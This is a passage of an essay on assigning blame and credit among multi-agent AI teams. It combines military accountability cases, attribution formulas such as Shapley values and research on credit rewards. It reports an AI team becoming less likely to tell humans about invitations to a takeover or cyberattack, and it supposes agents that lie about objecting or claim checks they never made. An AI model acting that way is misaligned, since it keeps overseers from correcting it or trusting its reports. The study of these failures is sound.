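| Marginal contribution | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average participation | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The Banzhaf index assigns more total blame than there was loss, which violates a condition that Triantafyllou and colleagues call validity. Marginal contribution meets this condition in the payment case, but it clears both helpers because neither could have stopped the payment alone. In the database case, it would blame each of the five parties for the whole loss.

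The Shapley value looks best in this table, but it can penalise an agent for improving. In one of their proofs, Triantafyllou and colleagues use a game in which two agents can each do nothing, take a half measure or take a full measure. The team scores 0 if both do nothing, 0.9 if at least one agent takes the half measure, which interferes with the full one, and 2 otherwise. If both do nothing, the team falls 2 points short of the best score and each agent gets a Shapley share of 1. If one agent then switches to the half measure, the team falls only 1.1 points short, but that agent's share rises to 1.1, the entire loss, because its partner can no longer improve the score alone.

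The problem also appeared in an experiment in which one agent moved a figure across a grid and a second could override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent planned its interventions using an estimate of how the first would behave. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned the second agent its lowest blame when this estimate was correct, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

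Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem entirely while also assigning the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and clearing agents that made no difference. For a one-off bill, I would give up the incentive to improve, since the agents cannot change what they have already done. For repeated penalties in training, that incentive matters more than assigning the whole loss.

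All five methods also compare what agents did with the best they could have done, which may not be what they ought to have done. In an example from the same paper, a driver runs a stop sign and hits a car travelling below the speed limit. The driver who ran the sign could not have avoided the crash, but the other driver could have avoided it by speeding. A calculation based only on outcomes gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. An investigator can reduce this problem by asking what would have happened if each agent had done its duty.

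### When more than one reconstruction is plausible

Suppose the evidence supports two accounts of a failure by agents X and Y. In one, X bears 0.7 of the blame and Y bears 0.3. In the other, X bears 0.4 and Y bears 0.6. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent its lowest share in any plausible account, so X gets 0.4 and Y gets 0.3. The remaining 0.3 stays unassigned.

This approach satisfies a property called Blackstone consistency, which means that no agent gets more blame under uncertainty than it would if the investigator knew the facts. The name comes from William Blackstone, the English jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The total blame also cannot be too high, as long as the underlying method never overstates it.

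The protection works only if the true account is among those considered. If X's true share were 0.2, the cautious method would still assign it twice that much blame. Adding accounts makes that error less likely but leaves more blame unassigned. If a third account gave X no share, the method would assign X no blame, however strong the evidence for the other two accounts.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested three ways of calculating Shapley shares from imperfect estimates of how agents behave. Treating the best estimate as true typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The second method kept the total blame from being too high but could still blame an individual too much. The third, more cautious method never blamed anyone too much, but it assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew. When they applied the same caution to marginal contribution and max-efficient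 rationality, even small errors in the estimates resulted in no blame for anyone.

These tests used the grid and a second game in which four agents had to divide themselves evenly between two levels. In the second game, the cautious shares took about 92 seconds to compute on a laptop, compared with two seconds for ordinary Shapley shares. An exact calculation has to consider every possible group of agents, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups.

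### How this caution compares with military standards of proof

Taken literally, Blackstone's ratio means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go. On that view, we should punish only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The standard of proof in an Army administrative investigation is only a little more than 50 per cent, which amounts to counting the two errors as equally bad.

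The cautious method differs from both because it ignores how probable each account is. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance, given the evidence, that the account with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 is correct. An administrative investigator would probably adopt that account and its shares. Averaging the two accounts by their probability would give 0.64 and 0.36. The cautious shares would be 0.4 and 0.3 whether that account were 80 or 20 per cent likely.

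A court-martial is more similar to the cautious method, because it must acquit if a reasonable doubt remains. But "reasonable" excludes far-fetched possibilities, and anyone using the cautious method must exclude them too. Deciding which accounts are plausible therefore serves much the same purpose as the standard of proof in a military case. An investigator should state the cut-off in advance, such as excluding any account less than 10 per cent likely, so that nobody can adjust it to protect a favourite.

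Separate proceedings can also leave blame unassigned. In the Black Hawk case, they produced conflicting findings about "tally two", and each pilot benefited from the version that favoured him. This may be fair to each pilot, but anyone who adds up the findings will underestimate how badly the pair performed.

Victims can still be compensated when some of the blame cannot fairly be assigned to any member of the unit. A commander is responsible for the whole result, as is a company that runs an AI team, so either can cover the unassigned share.

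The case for caution is much weaker when the aim is to correct software. A reprimand can end an innocent officer's career, while adjusting the wrong agent mostly wastes effort and may make that agent worse at its job. I think an investigator should usually use the shares averaged by probability for agents and keep the cautious shares for people. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that giving agents too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

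### What replays cannot settle

Even unlimited replays may not give exact shares of blame. Suppose the second worker in the database team deletes the tables in 40 per cent of replays where the warning is missing, as it was in the actual run, and in 10 per cent of replays where it is given. The warning clearly helps, but these rates don't establish for certain whether it would have prevented the deletion that actually happened.

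The runs that end in deletion despite the warning might all have ended that way without it, in which case the warning would have prevented 30 of every 40 deletions. Or the warning might itself have caused those deletions by confusing workers that would otherwise have left the tables alone, in which case it would have prevented all 40. Both explanations fit the replays, so the probability that the warning would have prevented this deletion is between 75 and 100 per cent.

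*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) addresses this problem for teams whose members each see only part of the situation. It uses a class of causal models that rules out some counterintuitive answers, but the choice of that class is an assumption that the record doesn't establish. For AI agents, it would help to save the random numbers used to choose each word. An investigator could then change the message and rerun the agent with the same random numbers, provided the arithmetic also matched.

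The division of blame also depends on how a cause is defined. In one example used by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin poisons the coffee only because he has seen the antidote go in. Under a standard definition, the antidote caused the man to survive, since he would have died from the poison without it. But if the bodyguard had not added the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore take into account what an agent knew when it chose its action.

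They tested their definition on a card game in which the agents took 12 actions in total. Correcting the flaws in older definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method. Two investigators with the same complete trace could therefore publish very different numbers even if neither made an arithmetical error.

They also close a loophole that appears when we count actions instead of agents. If an agent makes three mistakes, and the result would have changed only if all three had been different, each mistake has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. An agent could therefore lower its degree by making more mistakes. Under their methods, extra mistakes of this kind cannot reduce an agent's responsibility.

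### Orders, coercion and foresight

A formula based only on causes treats an order as one more event. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken, although they accept that moral judgment needs both. Military cases often depend on these factors, because a soldier acting by choice and one acting under orders may cause the same harm.

Gratch and Mao (2003), in *Automating After Action Review*, built a model of such judgments for an Army training simulator. They wanted to help leaders of after-action reviews find the decisions worth discussing, and to let simulated soldiers explain whom they blamed. The program starts with whoever directly caused the harm and checks whether a superior ordered the act. If so, it checks whether the subordinate could have obeyed without causing the harm. If he could not, responsibility moves to the superior,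 and the program repeats the checks one level up. It assigns the person it ends with high blame if he intended the harm and low blame if he did not foresee it.

In the main example, a trainee plays a lieutenant whose platoon is on its way to reinforce another unit in Bosnia when one of its vehicles seriously injures a civilian. The lieutenant orders his sergeant to send two squads ahead. The sergeant warns that this will split the force too thinly and suggests sending one, but the lieutenant repeats the order. The platoon is then too weak to help the civilian in time. The program moves responsibility from the squad leader to the sergeant and then to the lieutenant.

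Gratch and Mao's program also infers that the lieutenant intended to split his force, because he knew the split would result and rejected an alternative that seemed to offer the same benefits without it. That inference goes too far, since he may have thought that two squads would be more useful to the other unit and accepted the risk. The sergeant's warning shows that the lieutenant foresaw the split, and perhaps that he was reckless, but not that he intended it. Gratch and Mao acknowledge other limits, including that the program assigns all responsibility to one person, does not handle uncertainty, and misses pressure that comes from circumstances rather than orders.

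### Testing the models against human judgment

Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, later tested a fuller version on people. In one study, participants read about a company programme that harmed the environment and rated blame from 1 to 6. When a vice president warned of the harm and the chairman ordered the programme anyway, the chairman averaged 5.63 and the vice president 3.77. When the vice president also proposed a harmless alternative and the chairman overruled it, the vice president's average fell to 3.23. When the chairman let the vice president choose between programmes, the chairman averaged 4.13 and the vice president 5.20.

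An objection reduced the subordinate's blame a little, and freedom to choose increased it a lot. Each average comes from 30 people at one American university, so small differences may be due to chance.

Mao and Gratch also gave 27 people four versions of the firing squad and compared their judgments with both models.

| Version | Whom most people blamed | Chockler and Halpern's model | Mao and Gratch's model |
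|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | All the marksmen | All the marksmen | All the marksmen |
| A commander orders them to fire | Commander | Commander and all the marksmen | Commander |
| They refuse, he repeats the order and they obey | Commander | Commander and all the marksmen | Commander |
| He orders them to fire, but each chooses live bullets or blanks | Divided between those with live bullets and those men plus the commander | Depends on the set-up | Those with live bullets |

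The comparison is a little unfair to Chockler and Halpern. When there is a commander, their method gives him a degree of blame of 1 and each marksman 1/10. Listing them all as "blamed" hides this tenfold difference, which agrees fairly well with the answers of people who named only the commander. A rule that blamed the highest-ranking person would also have matched the majority in both versions where the marksmen had no choice.

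Agreement with public opinion does not make a judgment right. American military law excuses a soldier for obeying an unlawful order only if he did not know it was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder at My Lai, although he said he had been following orders. A program that moves all responsibility up the chain of command whenever an order leaves no harmless option would have cleared him if it accepted his account.

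AI agents need a similar limit. If developers train a worker to treat any valid order as a complete excuse, it will delete the tables even when it can see that 40,000 records are missing. The person who gives such an order should answer for it, but developers still need to correct the worker's willingness to follow it.

### Language models as judges of blame

Since people disagree and formulas leave things out, a company might ask a language model to judge instead. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one scenario, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the strike do. The platoon leader picks that building,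 and the workers are injured.

The methods discussed so far treat these three people differently. If the strike required all of them, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The general's degree of blame is close to 0 unless he should have asked about the buildings. In Gratch and Mao's model, responsibility passes from the soldier to the platoon leader but not to the general, because the general's order left the platoon leader a harmless option. This understates the responsibility of the soldier, who knew about the workers and could have spoken up.

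The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. The best, Grok-4.3, matched the human answer 58 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which two psychologists had independently agreed, so these were probably the clearer cases. Most models chose the exact level more accurately for responsibility than for blame, but ranked people more accurately by blame. A company could reasonably use a model to suggest whose conduct to examine first, but not to set the size of a penalty.

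Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models. From this activity, they could usually tell whether a person had acted deliberately and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and changing it shifted the models' judgments in the expected direction. Changing the activity that represented the person's ability to prevent the harm had the fewest clear effects. If larger models share this weakness, they may blame an agent like the database checker for failing to do something it had no permission to do.

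### Whether credit rules reward overstatement

Formulas for dividing credit after a success may also tempt agents to make their own part look bigger. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that a temptation of this kind is hard to remove. The worker in their model is honest but can choose among ways of producing a result that rely on other people's work to different degrees.

Suppose an agent can reuse a colleague's script and produce a result worth 100, or write its own and produce one worth 10. If the colleague's work accounts for all the value of the reused script, a Shapley division gives the agent a credit of 0 for reusing it and 10 for writing its own. The agent gets more credit by choosing the worse result because its own work contributes more to that result.

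Doron-Arad and Mossel show that this can happen under any rule that gives out credit exactly equal to the value of the result, gives nothing to those who could not contribute under any option, and creates no extra credit when overlapping contributions are considered together. The chosen result can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

The temptation disappears if the rule has no condition about overlapping contributions and the value is split equally among everyone who would contribute under at least one option. The agent then gets 50 for reusing the script and 5 for writing its own. But in the second case the colleague also gets 5 for a script that nobody used, and a large contribution earns no more than a small one. A manager could instead reward the agent for the quality of the result and record separately whose work it used.

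The fraudulent payment gives a simple example of an agent gaining from a lie, a possibility that Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem does not address. Suppose helper A falsely says that it objected, and the investigator believes it. The payment would then have stopped if either the lead or helper B had acted correctly, so the Shapley shares change from 2/3 to 1/2 for the lead, from 1/6 to 0 for A and from 1/6 to 1/2 for B. Because the lead's share also falls, it has a reason to support A's story.

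If the investigator considers both the true and the false account plausible, the cautious shares are 1/2 for the lead, 0 for A and 1/6 for B. This protects B from the lie, but A still escapes blame and the lead still benefits. With a trace, the investigator could look for A's objection.

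## Turning a finding into a correction

After a company has divided the blame among its agents, it still has to decide what to change. Suppose it finds that the planner dropped the warning. It could rewrite the planner's instructions and leave the other agents alone, or change how the whole team works, for instance by having every agent read the first worker's report before the second worker deletes anything. Commanders face a similar choice between reprimanding a lieutenant and retraining his unit. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force barred some officers from flying or controlling aircraft and also retrained its radar crews.

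Correcting one member is quicker and usually fairer when the evidence points to someone who knew enough to act differently. It achieves little if a replacement would have done the same thing. Correcting the whole unit makes more sense when several members could have caught the mistake, or when nobody can tell which of them missed it. But a reward or penalty that falls on everyone may hardly change what any one member does.

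### Why a team that shares its reward skips checks

In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when other people bear part of the loss. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) showed why paying a team for its total output does not eliminate this tendency.

Suppose five agents split a value of 30 equally if their task succeeds. Each agent can give up 1 to make a check that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The check is worth 3 to the team, but the agent that makes it receives only a fifth of that, or 0.6. This is less than the 1 it gives up, so it skips the check.

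All five agents end up worse off. If the chance of success is 40 per cent with no checks and 90 per cent with all five, each agent can expect 2.4 when nobody checks and 4.4 when everybody does, after a deduction for its own check. But an agent that skips its check while the other four do theirs can expect 4.8, so even a team that starts out careful has trouble staying careful.

No other way of dividing the 30 solves the problem for all five. An agent weighs its check correctly only if its own pay rises by 1 for every extra 1 the team produces. If sᵢ(x) is agent i's pay when the team produces x, every sᵢ would need a slope of 1, so the total pay of n agents would rise n times as fast as output. But the shares must add up to x (the "budget balance condition" in Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*), so their slopes must add up to 1.

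Holmstrom proposes bringing in an outsider, the principal, to run a scheme that does not balance. In the example, the principal could promise each agent the full 30 for success and charge each a fixed fee of 21.6. A check is then worth 3 to the agent that makes it, and if all five check, each still expects 4.4. But the principal loses 12 when the team succeeds and gains 108 when it fails. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that the principal could therefore profit by secretly paying one agent to shirk.

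A difference reward gives an agent the team's result minus what the result would have been without that agent's contribution. Here the reward averages 3 per check, so every agent makes one. The five rewards total 15 on average, and the team produces 27, so an employer could afford them. This is consistent with Holmstrom's result, which applies when pay can depend only on the team's total. To set a difference reward, someone also has to know what would have happened without the check.

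### Collective penalties

The principal's fee is a collective penalty, since all five agents lose 21.6 when one agent's omission makes the task fail. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that such schemes do not generally produce the best level of effort when agents dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one agent after a bad result, works over a wider range of conditions than any other contract that balances the budget. An army that used it would probably lose its soldiers' trust. Polybius describes Roman generals choosing about a tenth of a disgraced unit by lot for their comrades to beat to death, but his account does not establish whether Roman soldiers fled less often as a result.

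Better evidence comes from outside the armed forces. In 1969 Harriet Barrish, Muriel Saunders and Montrose Wolf divided a class of 24 schoolchildren into two teams. Any child who talked out of turn or left his seat earned a mark against his team, and the whole team could lose its privileges if it collected too many. During maths lessons, the share of observation periods with talking out of turn fell from about 96 to 19 per cent. Everybody could see who had earned a mark. When defiant pupils kept earning marks, the teacher removed them from their team, because the penalty had become unfair to the others.

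Haig Nalbantian and Andrew Schotter tested group pay in a 1997 laboratory study in which members could not see one another's effort. Schemes that set the group a fixed target did worse than schemes in which groups competed. A penalty for missing a target gives members a reason to watch one another but no way to do it.

Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan ran a field experiment with a bank in the Philippines whose borrowers were liable for one another's loans. The bank lifted this liability at randomly chosen centres but kept the weekly meetings. Three years later, defaults had not risen and the groups were larger. Collective liability seems to have done little to prevent defaults there, perhaps because the meetings already made it obvious who was behind on payments. It may also have put off reliable borrowers.

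Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had reason to keep quiet about each other's cheating. The honour code made it an offence to cheat or to tolerate cheating, and the only penalty was expulsion. A cadet who reported a friend would have ended that friend's career, and if he had already kept quiet for a time, he would have risked his own. In 1976 more than 150 cadets left after widespread cheating on an engineering assignment. An outside commission under the former astronaut Frank Borman thought that many others had escaped detection, and it recommended allowing penalties lighter than expulsion.

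This fits the earlier condition for honest reporting, because a collective penalty raises L, the loss from admitting a failure, for every member, which gives each a reason to help conceal the failure. Such a penalty is most likely to lead members to monitor one another when it is modest and they can see and stop one another's mistakes.

Another remedy for free riding is to declare one member responsible. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when this solves the problem. Giving teams of AI agents a safety lead, which made them more careful, is a similar arrangement.

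### What changes when the team is software

A reward in training is only a number, so developers don't have to divide it among the agents. They usually give every agent the team's full reward, which removes most of Holmstrom's problem. Each of the five agents would then receive 30 for a success, and a check would earn an agent 3 on average, well above the 1 it gives up by checking.

The remaining problem is noise, because the agent receives 30 whenever the team succeeds, whether or not its own check made a difference. Suppose the other four agents always check, and the team succeeds in 80 per cent of runs without the fifth agent's check and 90 per cent with it. A developer comparing separate runs needs about 100 with the check and 100 without before the difference is twice its standard error, the amount by which chance would typically move it. If the developer could replay each run with and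 without the check under the same chance events, and the check never caused a failure, 36 pairs would be enough.

The second change is that retraining one agent retrains every copy of its model, whereas a developer can change one agent's instructions, role or permissions without changing the others'. The copies receive different instructions, so they can still learn different habits, and training on planners' messages mostly affects how the model behaves when told to plan. But the effects can spread to other roles. A model that has learned to forward every warning as a planner might give customers too many caveats when it answers their questions.

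### One reward for everyone

In the simplest kind of training, the developer runs the team several times on the same task and compares each run's score with the average. Training then makes everything the agents wrote in above-average runs more likely and everything they wrote in below-average runs less likely. After the loss of the customer records, this would discourage the first worker's honest report of warnings as much as the planner's omission. Training would correct the error only over many runs, and only if honest reports appeared more often in the successful ones.

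*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) showed that this crude method can train a fairly large team. A lead agent could hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights, and they communicated through a message board. The researchers ran 16 attempts at each task and applied a single result to everything the agents wrote in an attempt, apart from small deductions for faulty tool calls. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent.

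The full team outscored the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Much of this gain came from extra computation, since a single agent allowed to write as much text as the team recovered about four fifths of it, though it took about three times as long. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable team with separate credit for each agent, so their result shows that a team can learn without such credit but leaves open whether the credit would have helped.

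The method may also discourage agents from reporting to outsiders. When agents were invited in tests to join a takeover or a cyberattack, they almost always refused, but they became less likely to tell a human about it as training went on. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting dipped and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. If they are right, a developer who rewards a team only for its results should separately reward honest reports to people.

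A team reward also goes to members who contribute nothing. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares ways of rewarding agents that search a set of documents for contradictions. Suppose two members find the same contradiction and a third makes only wrong claims. A team reward gives all three the same amount. Rewarding each member for its own success gives both finders full credit for a single discovery. Shapley credit splits the credit for the discovery between them and penalizes the third member for its errors.

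### Difference rewards

A developer can write agent i's difference reward as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the team's score, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is the same with agent i's action taken out or replaced by a default. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described the idea in 1999. It requires one extra calculation for each agent, and in most tasks that means running part of the episode again.

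*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested counterfactual credit against other rewards in a simulated wildfire. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) tried to contain a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. At each step, the simulator replayed the spread of the fire without one agent's intervention and credited that agent with the burning it had prevented. The burn score combines how much of the map burned with how long it burned, so lower is better.

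| What each agent received | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The team's reward | 26.6% |
| Credit for treating cells on or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit predicted by a trained model | 27.0% |

The difference reward did better than each of the others in all eight pairs of training runs. Its advantage over the reward in the second row is instructive because a crew can work hard beside a fire without saving anything. But the replay has to use the same random events as the original. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread differently in the replay, the variance of the credit became 934 times larger, and 47 per cent of the credits were negative even though no intervention could make the fire worse.

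Difference rewards fail when two agents duplicate each other. If two crews treat the same cell identically, removing either changes nothing, so both earn zero. Two independent checkers that catch the same error would also earn zero, and training might then teach both to stop checking. The developer could avoid this by rewarding each checker for all the errors it catches, even those the other also catches.

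How far into the future the comparison extends also matters. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained two chefs in the video game Overcooked. A counter separates the chefs, and only one can reach the ingredients, which he has to pass to the other. When the chefs shared the bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot, the team averaged 65.6 points. When the whole bonus went to the chef who put it in, the other chef stopped passing ingredients and the average fell to 0.4, although the total bonus for each event was the same.

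A difference reward that covered only the moment of cooking would have the same flaw. A reward that ran to the end of the game would credit the supplier, because no soup reaches a customer without him. In the database team, rewarding only the checker for catching errors could likewise teach the workers that their warnings were worth nothing.

### Credit from a learned critic

Many tasks cannot be rerun from the middle. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which predicts what a rerun would have shown. Developers train a second model, the critic, to estimate the team's final score from the situation and everyone's actions. An agent's credit is the predicted score for the action it took minus the average predicted score for all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one.

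Suppose the planner forwards a warning 70 per cent of the time. If the critic predicts a score of 0.9 when the planner forwards it and 0.5 when it does not, the weighted average is 0.78. Forwarding the warning receives a credit of 0.12, and dropping it receives −0.28.

The accuracy of the credit depends on the critic. The last row of the wildfire table comes from a critic of this type, which did no better than the shared reward. Moghaddasi examined four such critics and found that their predictions explained 91 to 95 per cent of the variation in the team's results. Yet the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replays. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

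A critic can learn to predict most of the variation in the final score without learning what one crew adds, because most of that variation depends on how the fire is going. It is also trained only on the results of actions that agents took, so its estimates for other actions are guesses. Language models add another difficulty, because nobody can list every message that an agent could have written. COMA is now mainly of historical interest for teams of language models, but newer methods still use its idea of comparing an action with the agent's other options.

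### Removing an agent from a language-model team

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to a pair of language models, the first of which reasons about a maths problem before the second answers it. The first model's credit is the pair's score minus the score the second gets alone. The second model needs a different rule, because without that model there is no answer to score.

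Compared with a shared reward under the same training algorithm, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested, or 5 to 11 more correct answers. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, a competition set of only 40 problems, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, the method lowered one model's score on MATH500 from 87.0 to 84.4 per cent. It also used more computation than the shared-reward teams had, because it made extra calls to the program that checks answers. Li and colleagues reasonably present it as often helpful rather than always better.

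*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a larger system, SHARP, in which a planner gives subtasks to workers that search the web and use other tools. The paper calls the credit Shapley-based, but it calculates only a difference reward for each worker, which is the result with the worker minus the result without it. This requires only one extra evaluation per worker, far fewer than an exact Shapley value would require in a large team.

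SHARP averaged 32.56 per cent across four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best of the teams trained without this credit. On one of the four, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.0 to 47.6 per cent, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0, and crediting both raised it to 50.8. The share of worker calls that harmed the result fell from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent. But the planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so a subtask that ruins the answer lowers the planner's credit no more than one that has no effect.

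### When difference rewards beat Shapley-style credit

The fairest division of credit may not be the best for learning. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in teams diagnosing rare diseases. Three specialists, all running on GPT-5, discussed a patient's record for up to three rounds, and a coordinator ranked ten possible diagnoses. From 30 cases, the researchers took the quarter of the specialists' remarks with the highest credit and had a model turn them into short written lessons that later teams could look up. The method doesn't require retraining the model, so a company that rents one could also use it.

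The credit rule determined whose remarks became lessons. The simplest rule divided credit according to a judge's scores for each remark. The difference reward required rerunning the discussion round without one specialist. The Shapley-style rule averaged each specialist's effect over a sample of the possible orderings of the specialists.

| Credit rule | Right disease ranked first | In the top three | In the top ten |
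|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 39% | 51% | 75% |
| Difference reward | 40% | 53% | 74% |
| Shapley-style | 35% | 49% | 75% |

The difference reward's lead of one point over the judge's scores could easily be due to chance. The Shapley-style rule's deficit of five points is harder to attribute to chance, and the team given that rule's lessons was no better at naming the disease first than the best comparison team without lessons. Hu and colleagues found that the rule favoured remarks that helped the specialists agree, such as advice to integrate colleagues' comments coherently. Such remarks help a little in almost any group, but the remark that settles a diagnosis may matter only in a particular group, so averaging over many groups dilutes its credit.

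Part of the deficit may come from sampling too few orders, and the study covers only one way of using credit on one kind of task. Still, the difference reward needed fewer reruns, one per specialist, and was at least as accurate. Hu and colleagues recommend it as the default, reserving Shapley credit for cases where fairness matters most. That is sensible because language models aren't owed a fair share of the credit.

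The same approach can work on smaller units than an agent. In *MASkills* (2026), each agent has a set of written skills, and a critic model describes in words how each skill affected the result compared with not using it. The critic comments separately on anything that no single skill explains, which may mean that the agent needs a new skill. These comments are easier for a person to inspect than a change in weights, but they are still a model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

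### Replaying from a recorded point

Removing an agent's message gives the agents after it an input they would never normally see, and they may fail for that reason alone. If the planner's message to the second worker were removed, the worker might do nothing. The comparison would then measure the value of having a planner, but the company wants to know whether this planner chose the right words.

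In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace the message instead of removing it. Their method, C3, returns the team to a recorded point and has the same agent write several alternative messages. The rest of the team then continues from each one to the end, usually several times. A message's credit is its average score minus the average for the alternatives. For example, if the planner writes two versions of a message, and one leads to success in three of four continuations and the other in one of four, their credits are 0.5 and −0.5.

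The researchers first tested how well C3 assigned credit, using a pair of agents solving maths problems. With four continuations for each message, C3 ranked the alternative messages much as a separate set of 16 continuations did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between two sets of 16 was only 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of 0.29.

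They then trained the pair five times with each method, using a small model called Qwen3-4B. C3 scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 for MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same credit, and 69.3 for MAPPO, which relies on a critic. All three had the same number of runs per problem, but C3 needs less text because it reuses everything before the point of change. For each problem, it wrote two versions of the first agent's message and four continuations of each, for a total of 10 messages, while eight separate runs of both agents take 16.

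In a second experiment, with longer answers, C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO. But it raised the average score over four sets of problems by only 2.3 points from the untrained model's, compared with 1.2 points for MAPPO, and the researchers trained just one model with each method. The large gain on MATH500 may therefore depend partly on the tight limit on answer length in the first experiment.

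The method has trouble with long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the first agent's messages. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. Noise grew only moderately as chains got longer. The correlation fell mainly because the first agent's choice of words made almost no difference to the final answer in the longest chain. An investigator who replays such a team may be unable to tell which opening message was better, and should probably look for the fault further along the chain.

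C3 also requires a trace that contains every tool result, stored memory and decision about who acts next, and the developer has to be able to restore them. This is easy for maths problems, but resetting the database team's messages would not bring back the 40,000 deleted records, so the company would need a copy of the database to run the continuations on.

### Matching the correction to the finding

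Credit methods all assign a number to an agent or a message, but some failures do not belong to either. An investigator can often find the cause by putting a different model in the planner's position, with the same instructions and input, and replaying the run from there. If the original model drops the warning in 16 of 20 replays and the substitute drops it in 1, the problem is the original model. If both drop it most of the time, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the form of the message.

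| What the investigation found | Evidence for it | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acted badly | It had the information, authority and means to do better, and a substitute does better | Its instructions, or the model in that role |
| A link failed | Each side acted reasonably on its own understanding of the message | The form of the message, and what the receiver must confirm |
| The coordinator failed | Different workers fail in similar ways under the same coordinator | The coordinator's instructions, and its power to act alone |
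| The operating conditions were at fault | Any competent agent in that position would have failed | Permissions, tools, staffing or time |

Retraining comes later than the changes in the last column, and makes sense when the same habit appears in several roles or teams and the developer controls the weights. A single bad run is poor evidence of a habit. Retraining should also not discourage repairs. A rule that penalised everything after the first error would teach agents to leave other agents' mistakes alone. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose locating the first error in a failed run and sparing any later agent that tried to fix it, though they have not tested the proposal.

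When the fault lies in the link between two agents, splitting the blame evenly between them can make matters worse. After the "tally two" call, a penalty might have made the wingman slower to speak and the lead pilot slower to ask. Requiring a fixed phrase corrects how both pilots communicate without judging either of them.

A coordinator deserves separate treatment because its errors reach every agent it directs. Armies can remove a commander whose units keep failing under different subordinates. A company can replace a coordinator just as easily, but the new one may be a copy with the same tendencies. Requiring a second approval before the coordinator can order a deletion protects the company whichever model fills the role. If the coordinator failed because it never received the information it needed, the company should correct the reporting and leave the coordinator in place.

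Penalties are most harmful when the operating conditions are at fault. If developers penalised the checker for missing the lost records, it could only learn to reject every copy or to claim comparisons it had not made. Giving the checker access to the old database and turning the backups on again would take minutes, and the company can do both before deciding how much to blame the planner.

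## Checking that the correction worked

Neither a reprimand nor a new rule shows how often the failure will happen from now on. The F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq had been reminded of a rule a week earlier, and the lead pilot still did not follow it. Serious failures are usually rare, so a unit that has just had one will probably go some time without another even if nobody corrects anything.

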